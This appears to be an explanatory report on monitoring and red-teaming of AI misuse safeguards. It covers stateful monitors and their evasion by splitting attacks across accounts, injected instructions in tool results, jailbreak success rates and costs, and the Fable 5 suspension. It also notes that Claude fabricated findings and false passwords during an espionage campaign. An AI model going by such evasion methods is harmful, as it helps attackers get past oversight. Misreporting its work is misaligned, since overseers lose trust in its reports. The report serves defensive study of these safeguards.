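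The effect of a monitor's false-positive rate also depends on whether the rate applies to messages, conversations or accounts. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and its errors are independent, an honest user with 100 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A monitor used for months therefore needs either a much lower error rate per conversation than would seem adequate in a short test, or a rule that ignores isolated flags.

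Time to detection is the number of hours, messages or harmful steps that pass before a monitor first correctly flags an attack. If two monitors both catch 90% of attacks, one that does so after three steps is far more useful than one that needs 30. Testers can also estimate the harm done by then from the stage the attack has reached. Scanning a company's network is less serious than copying its customer database, even if both take ten steps.

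### Giving the monitor a memory

Brown and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how well a monitor works without memory. They tested Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and scored it by AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on fragments of harmful tasks. Further training on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

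The simplest kind of memory keeps a user's most recent requests, up to about 100, but on a busy account ordinary requests soon push out the suspicious ones. The researchers instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model read them together. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. The memory apparently helps most when the model can work out what the requests have in common. But false positives rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's traffic, as they normally do for anyone who also uses the service for work.

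This design requires the developer to know which requests come from the same person. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that requirement and looked for related activity across accounts. Their system works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. A second model converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
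3. The system places the request in a cluster with similar requests from any account.
4. If a request looks suspicious enough, or its cluster has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious related requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

Because few requests reach the last step, about 99% of traffic suffers almost no delay.

The researchers hid attacks on hacking exercises among harmless conversations. A standard monitor nearly always caught an attack that stayed within one conversation, typically while the attacker was still gaining access. When the attack was spread across several accounts, the same monitor caught only about a fifth of cases, and attackers could complete essentially the whole break-in before being detected.

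The clustering monitor did moderately better. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47% per conversation, compared with 55% for the best standard monitor at the same rate. A more sensitive setting caught 85% at a false positive rate of 4.3%, while the standard monitor had to flag 9% of harmless conversations to match it. In the slowest cases, the attacker still completed about 25 harmful steps before detection, down from 37.

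Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. They also had six people with full knowledge of how the monitor worked attack successive versions of it for two months. Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variants of the same prompt from different accounts. The researchers concede that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

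### A benchmark that scores timing

Different teams test monitors on different attacks, so their figures are hard to compare. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) proposes a common test with about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work. In one group, the user splits a harmful goal into three to 13 requests. In another, the user is honest, but the agent obeys a malicious instruction in an email or other tool result. The test also includes harmless transcripts and ones in which the agent refuses, for comparison.

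The benchmark scores whether a monitor raises a flag and when it raises the first one. Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it takes the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In one 72-message transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between those messages counts as timely. A first flag at message 71 would be too late, because the attacker would already have the data.

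Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups, which differed in what information the monitor receives and what it evaluates. The table gives results for four of them, all running on the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B, with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor sees and judges | Split-up tasks: detected | Split-up tasks: first flag in time | Injected instructions: detected | Injected instructions: first flag in time |
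|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only; judges its action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole conversation so far; judges the intent of the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | – |
| The whole conversation so far; judges the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotations that a first model extracts from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

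Memory of the conversation raised detection of split-up tasks by about 16 percentage points (first and third rows). None of the set-ups keeps information from other conversations or accounts, so the benchmark can't test the kind of monitoring that Brown's two teams studied.

On tasks split into parts, even the best set-up raised its first flag at the right point in only about half of the harmful transcripts. Almost all the mistimed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that were harmless on their own. An early flag may interrupt legitimate work if it halts the agent, but could be useful if it only adds the account to an investigator's queue.

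The monitor in the second row flagged at least 63% of the harmless transcripts in the injection test, whatever the threshold. But those transcripts also contain the malicious instruction, and count as harmless because the agent ignored it, so the monitor was flagging real attempts at an attack. Similarly, with most of the models the researchers tried, monitors that judge actions flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues treat these as false positives, which makes sense if the monitor is meant to stop the agent. But someone investigating an account would probably want to see a refused request for help with phishing.

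Several features of the test make the monitors look better than they would in real use. A false positive rate of 10% would be unworkable on a large public service. The researchers chose the threshold for the timing score using the test data. Choosing it on separate data lowered Gemma's timing scores on split-up tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools. The transcripts are also fixed, so no attacker adapts to the monitor.

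### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* disclosed the best-known real case in November 2025. The company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude received the work as separate technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

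Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than any person could work. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the campaign, using Claude to analyse the data. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

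Monitoring therefore caught an attack that refusal training and real-time blocking had let through, which is good evidence that it adds protection. But it caught the attack only after the group had broken into a handful of its targets and taken data from at least one technology company. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. It is unclear how much monitoring limited the damage, because Claude also hindered the attackers by making up findings and claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

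Anthropic's account of the campaign has little independent confirmation. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues cyberattacks, has an entry on the campaign, but it closely follows Anthropic's description. Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so its account omits any work they did with other models.

More recent cases suggest that monitors have very little time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, attackers went from first access to bulk theft of a software company's data within hours. In another, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In such cases, an investigation that lasts days is too slow to stop the first theft, though it can stop the next one.

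Detection was sometimes much slower. One attacker stole a key that let software use an AI model on a victim's account, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen keys make misuse harder to detect by tracking individual users, because the attacker's requests are mixed with those of a real customer whose past use looks legitimate.

### What threat reports cannot count

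Threat reports cover only misuse that a company caught, and only some of that. Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report for being notable or new rather than typical. The 832 accounts in its earlier study, all banned between March 2025 and March 2026, are a broader sample, but Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment and did not count the rest. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of these accounts, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware. That figure covers only well-documented attackers whom Anthropic caught, and attackers who did less or hid it better may have behaved quite differently.

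A change in the number of bans is just as hard to interpret, because it could result from more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy. Bengio and colleagues find important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, partly because models and attacks change too fast for anyone to collect systematic data.

The missing denominator is the total number of accounts engaged in misuse, caught or not. Developers could estimate it by having investigators review a random sample of accounts that no tool has flagged. The sample would have to be large, because if one account in 10,000 is misusing the service, a review of 30,000 would find about three. Sampling more heavily among accounts with middling suspicion scores would reduce the number of reviews needed, provided the developer corrected the estimate for the uneven sampling. A developer could also have trusted testers imitate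 attackers on the live service without telling the investigators, then count how many testers the investigators catch. This measures the detection rate directly, but only for the attacks the testers think of.

Developers can also use cases that outsiders discover to estimate how many attackers a monitor misses. Suppose a developer's monitor caught 80 attackers in a year, and police and security firms independently identified 20 attackers who had used the same model, 12 of whom the monitor had already caught. The monitor therefore caught 60% of the outsiders' cases. If it caught the same share of all attackers, there were about 80 ÷ 0.6, or 133, and it missed about 53. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Here it would probably underestimate the total, because conspicuous attackers are easier for both the developer and the outsiders to find. Figures on total bans,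 successful appeals and the time from first harmful request to ban would also help, and developers should already have most of them.

### Approved partners and the public

A developer can also reduce how much it relies on monitoring by limiting who gets the most dangerous capabilities. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had the company's strongest safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Mythos 5 still has guardrails against cyberattacks and biological terrorism. This arrangement suits dual-use requests, such as requests for working exploits, because the developer knows who is asking and whom to contact if something looks wrong.

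There is little field evidence that such tiers reduce misuse. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. The only misuse of any kind it reported on these models was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model without permission. All the other cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

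This is encouraging but weak evidence. Fable 5 was available for only about 65 of the roughly 270 days the report covers, and the report includes only a selection of notable cases. Attackers could also get useful help from older models, which gave them less reason to try to get past the new model's safeguards. Even if misuse of Fable 5 is rare, the reason may be its classifiers rather than the decision to reserve Mythos 5 for partners. A better test would compare the rate of detected misuse per active account before and after a developer moved the same capability behind an approval process, using the same monitor throughout.

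The disruption to legitimate users is easier to see. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not bar. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Axios called the interruption "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and other early adopters.

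If Anthropic had already verified its customers' nationality, it could have kept the service running for some of them. Identity checks would also help a monitor link several accounts to one person. But they require millions of honest people to hand over personal documents, which the company must then protect. They also would not have stopped the attacker with the stolen key.

Approval also takes time and favours organisations that a developer or government already trusts. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, after government approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners in the US and abroad. Security researchers outside the programme have to use Fable 5, which blocks some legitimate defensive work.

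## How testers attack safeguards and what they have found

Unlike developers monitoring a live service, testers who attack safeguards (called red-teaming) know every attack that was tried, so they can count how many got through. Results for the same model can still vary widely depending on who attacks, for how long and with what tools.

### How to build a safeguard test

Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), a developer should first state what its safeguards must achieve. It can start from its usage policy. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them, because a novice with one account is much easier to stop than a criminal group with its own programmers.

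The developer then lists its safeguards. Some limit what a user can get from the model, some keep attackers from reaching it, and some keep the others effective as new attacks appear. The developer gathers evidence that the safeguards work, plans regular retests, and decides whether all this meets the requirement. The institute recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. This is sensible because a developer that sets its own requirement and judges its own results has an interest in passing.

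Much of the evidence comes from sets of harmful requests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, each scored with its own four to seven yes-or-no questions. Requests that are harmful no matter who makes them are hard to find. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for technical requests in which the information itself is dangerous, and excluded those that become ordinary once the user leaves out the motive. For example, someone who asks how to get a gun to shoot a crowd could ask only how to get a gun.

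The researchers had a language model draft 180 technical requests, and two outside experts rated each one. The experts agreed least on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones. The researchers then added 180 requests that openly state a harmful purpose.

Testers also have to decide how much time, money, skill and knowledge of the safeguards the attacker gets, and whether the attacker can keep trying after failed attempts. A tester who can send thousands of harmful prompts without being banned has an advantage over most real attackers. But a real attacker may have more time and can learn from what others publish.

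Nobody can read several hundred thousand answers, so Timm and colleagues used automated graders. These counted an attack as successful only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. FAR.AI staff graded 600 answers by hand and agreed with the automated verdict on 89% of them. The automated graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the study's totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

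Finally, testers should compare the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak can make a model less accurate, as Cunningham and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4, so a detailed answer may still be wrong. When the UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a jailbreak, it counts only jailbreaks that extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Outsiders who use a model through its public interface usually have no version without safeguards to compare it with. Timm and colleagues took their checklists from the answers of another model, a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and did not check whether the answers they obtained were correct. They cite recent research that found this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable.

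### Success rates, expert hours and dollars

The attack success rate is the easiest measure to calculate, but tests with single prompts can miss differences between models that appear when attackers persist. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker kept trying. Single prompts succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4, so the two models looked almost equally safe. In the longer conversations, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. There is no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other, because three Amazon models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations than against single prompts.

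The rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Suppose testers try 100 jailbreaks on 100 requests each, and 1% of the 10,000 attempts succeed. Each jailbreak may have worked on one request, or a single jailbreak may have worked on all 100. The second case is much worse, because anyone who finds that jailbreak can get an answer to every request on the list. So testers also measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak.

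One way to measure the strength of a model's safeguards is to record how many hours an expert needs to get past them. This accounts for an attacker who adapts, but the result also depends on the particular expert and on luck. If an expert's chance of success were the same every minute, the times recorded for two equally well-defended models, with one search each, would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. Having several experts work separately on each model would give a more reliable figure, but it would be expensive.

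Another way is to estimate the cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who works through a pool of possible jailbreaks, tries each on a few requests and tests only the promising ones thoroughly. The cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

Suppose an attempt costs two cents, a candidate takes 20 attempts on average, and one candidate in 50 works. The attacker should then expect to spend $20 to find one that works. The researchers also adjust for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer separate ways in than ten different tricks.

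The estimated cost depends greatly on how efficiently the attacker works. For chemical weapons requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is $307 for an attacker who screens candidates first and about $3,300 for one who tests every candidate on the full 103 requests. Both figures cover only the price of using the model, and leave out the cost of building the attack tools, the attacker's time and any accounts the developer closes. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures to compare models, not to estimate what a real attacker would pay.

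### Ten minutes for one model, seven hours for another

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks with very different amounts of effort. It compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

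The institute gives one time for each model, so the ratio of about 40 is rough. The kind of work involved is better evidence of progress, because someone had to invent the second attack, whereas anyone who knew where to look could have copied the first. Both attacks worked about equally well once found, however, so the improvement was in how long it took to find them.

Progress also varied between companies. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent models, while other models took specialists many hours to break. It attributes most of the difference to how much work a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which models the company gives its best defences.

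The same model can be much easier to break on one subject than on another. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, reported that breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have concentrated on biology, and the institute suggests that subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to block without annoying honest users. Safeguards can be patchy even within a subject, and some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. The type of access matters too, since testers broke open-weight models about as quickly as the least protected commercial ones.

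The institute found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their resistance to attacks. It compared their scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so the relationship could be different for biology alone. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume the next model will be safer simply because it is more capable. It may even be easier to attack if its developer doesn't also improve the classifiers around it.

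### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The institute doesn't name the models in these comparisons. FAR.AI names them and ran the same attacks on each company's model. Timm and colleagues collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester designed another 500. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

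Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers used three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The last round used all 72 requests in the domain, and an attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%). With accurate grading, an attack that works on 75% of requests would pass the first round about 97% of the time, and one that works on 30% would pass about 19% of the time. The first round therefore removes most weak attacks using only eight requests per attack, while losing few strong ones.

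| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

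Timm and colleagues found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either. The gap between the two pairs of companies is too large to be chance. Grok and Gemini ran at their highest reasoning level, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so their safeguards might be even weaker at lower settings.

Skill made attacks much more likely to be universal. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's, and for Gemini the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model. Random and expert attacks tended to do best against the same models in the same domains, which suggests that the expert was exploiting known weak points more efficiently, not finding new ones.

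A newer model was not always safer. Expert-designed attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains they produced about as many or more on Grok 4.5.

The biology results need some care because the automated graders missed a third of the successful attacks there. If they missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fail the three-quarters rule. Ten jailbreaks passed on Grok 4.3, so the misses were not spread that evenly. But random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and grading errors may be part of the reason for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grading errors are less likely to explain Anthropic's and OpenAI's results, since FAR.AI's staff read 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after review,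 found no successful jailbreak among them.

FAR.AI's public claims about cost went further than its data. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. But $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the jailbreaks was universal in biology. FAR.AI also gave a cost of $24 for cyber alone, whereas the technical paper estimates $206 for an attacker who screens candidates and then confirms one. The $24 is presumably total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A serious attacker could easily afford either amount, so the difference hardly affects the conclusion about Grok.

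A test with different attacks supports the top and bottom of the ranking. When the security company F5 (2026) added new models to its security index in August, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* places Grok 4.7 third, so the July results may be a poor guide to xAI's current safeguards.

### What zero successes in 1,000 attacks can rule out

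Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random attacks does not mean that none exists. If a share *p* of all possible attacks worked, the probability of drawing *n* at random and finding no successes would be

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* still reasonably compatible with the result. For large *n*, this value is very close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,000 attacks, the upper limit on *p* is 0.3% at 95% confidence.

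FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a limit of 0.3% still allows for 300,000 or more working jailbreaks. The true number for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol may well be zero, but this test can't distinguish between zero and many thousands. Any successes the procedure missed would raise the limit. If it recognised only half of the universal jailbreaks it tried, the limit would double to 0.6%.

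The rule also applies only to attacks drawn at random from this set. The expert's 500 attacks were not a random sample, so they can't be added to the 1,000 to get a tighter limit. A real attacker wouldn't choose at random either. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's attacks were about 25 times as likely to be universal as random ones, so even if very few random attacks are universal, the rate could be much higher among attacks a skilled person would choose.

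The $14,000 figure comes from the same calculation. If 0.3% of attacks worked, an attacker would try about 333 on average before finding one, and $14,000 is the estimated average cost of that search. Timm and colleagues give the same amount for every case in which random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. The figure therefore reflects how far they searched, and can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better defended.

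### Attackers who adapt

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers because they cost too much to run thousands of times. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore got their perfect scores without being tested against these attacks.

None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was universal against GPT-5.5. But according to The Decoder, a technology news site, the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000, well below the $14,000 that FAR.AI estimated for GPT-5.5's successor.

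However, the institute and FAR.AI may have tested different safeguards. OpenAI updated its defences after the institute's test, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June, so it may have faced stronger defences.

According to Penligent, a security company, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and OpenAI confirmed this in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies its release. Penligent's account is second-hand, but it fits the institute's earlier results. It is also compatible with FAR.AI's result, because the institute's testers can adapt their attacks and because FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol only after the card appeared on 9 July, by which time OpenAI may have fixed what the institute found.

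OpenAI says it reproduces each jailbreak reported to it, adds a defence and tests again. Like adversarial training, this gives less assurance about new attacks than about known ones, so the time needed to find the next jailbreak is more informative than whether OpenAI has fixed the last one.

Developers also search for jailbreaks automatically. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time for this, equivalent to one processor running for about 80 years. Even a long search that finds nothing is evidence of strong safeguards only if the method can find the jailbreaks that people find.

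OpenAI separately tested the GPT-5.6 models without their classifiers, using attackers that probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. So if the complete system is harder to break than its predecessor, the added layers are a more likely reason than better refusals by the model itself. OpenAI also says its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. That could mean that fewer attacks succeed, that more honest work gets blocked, or both. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience honest users.

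OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, describes the company's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as itself significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on OpenAI's own tests and on internal and external attacks. It says OpenAI also checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The overview gives no success rate, number of expert hours or cost for the claimed improvement, so readers can't tell from it whether an expert would now need a day or a month to jailbreak Astra.

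### A minimum standard

FAR.AI used its set of attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defences that stop all the known or easily found attacks in the set from reliably getting practical help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. The necessary defences are publicly described, and more than one developer already uses them. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not make a model secure. Failing it is more informative, because it means people with ordinary skills and little money can break the model in ways that competitors have already learned to prevent.

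A low bar of this kind is useful, especially for governments that buy AI services and can't run their own tests. But developers may train their models to resist the techniques on the list while remaining vulnerable to others, so FAR.AI will have to keep changing the list, as it plans to do. The leaderboard also doesn't account for false positives. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in mid-July, before Anthropic narrowed the model's biology filters, so its perfect score in biology may partly reflect filters that also blocked honest users' requests.

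*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers address the second weakness by publishing false positive rates alongside their results on shared tests. It also recommends that they report how easily testers got past the safeguards and how well the model performed once they had. Developers would report these results separately for each way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. FAR.AI sent all its attacks through developers' interfaces for programmers, so its results may not hold for the same companies' consumer apps.

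## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A count of jailbreaks gives equal weight to one that gets a model to find a flaw any security scanner would catch and one that gets it to help with every stage of a cyberattack. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and they had no common scale for rating it. Two draft scales appeared over the next five months.

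Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic typically considers its severity low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviours. Breadth is only a rough guide to danger, though. A narrow jailbreak that produced one working attack on a power grid could do far more harm than a universal jailbreak of a model capable of only beginner-level hacking.

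### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Within days, Amazon researchers reported a way to make it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the White House, according to WireByte's *US Bans Fable 5* (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

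At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received the export control directive, which barred even the company's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes sending the model a test message about once a minute until his access stopped at 9:59 pm.

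Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. Tom's Hardware reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. The government lifted them on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

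### What the two sides disagreed about

The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". Officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so Fable 5 could return to general release. CNAS says the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

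These are reasons to act quickly, but they are little help in judging how much the jailbreak would have helped an attacker. Anthropic complained on 12 June that the directive gave no details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

Anthropic mainly argued that weaker models could do the same things. In its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, an attacker gained almost nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5.

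This is a strong argument, but the evidence for it comes only from Anthropic. Its account doesn't include the code that the models examined or the number of attempts each model needed. Two models may both be able to find a flaw, but one that finds it in every attempt is much more useful to an attacker searching thousands of programs than one that finds it once in 50.

The demonstration code is also harder to dismiss than the vulnerabilities. According to Windows Report, Anthropic at first said its safeguards had stopped the researchers from getting working exploit code. Anthropic later acknowledged the demonstration but said the reported technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Both statements could be true if the demonstration fell short of a usable attack. But in July Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so this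 part of the report looks closer to a narrow harmful jailbreak than a minor one.

The new classifier's block rate of over 99% is also Anthropic's own figure. It applies only to the reported technique, and Anthropic didn't say how many extra false alarms the classifier causes. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's summary of what the government's testers concluded.

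Outside opinion is limited but leans towards Anthropic's view. WireByte names Katie Moussouris among the security researchers who supported that view. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but it tested the model after Anthropic had added the new classifier. In August, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* still called the cause of the shutdown an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

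Another finding is more concerning. According to CNAS, Anthropic reports in its Fable 5 model card that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to multi-step agent tasks within days. CNAS doesn't give the range of requests on which it worked. Unless the jailbreak reached only the safety margin, it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor.

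### The two severity scales

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune (2026) described the plan as a common scoring system with a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but found no confirmation that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's framework.

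Both use the same four criteria under slightly different names. The first two concern what an attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could lead to real attacks.

| Criterion | Anthropic's draft, from low to high | Frontier Model Forum, from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | From nothing beyond existing tools to expert-level output or a large saving of experts' time | From no improvement on existing tools to roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
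| Breadth or scope | From a single vulnerability to many targets and types of attack | From one action or target to at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of use in an attack | From skilled prompting with many retries to success on the first or second try | From constant steering by an expert to an automated attack that a novice can start |
| Ease of discovery | From months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter, to a public technique | From great expense or privileged access to a technique anyone can look up |

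The third criterion measures skill with language models, while capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak could therefore produce expert-level attacks for someone who knows little about security but is very good at prompting. Anthropic lowers the capability gain score if only a few of the jailbreak's many outputs work, because the attacker needs expert knowledge to identify them.

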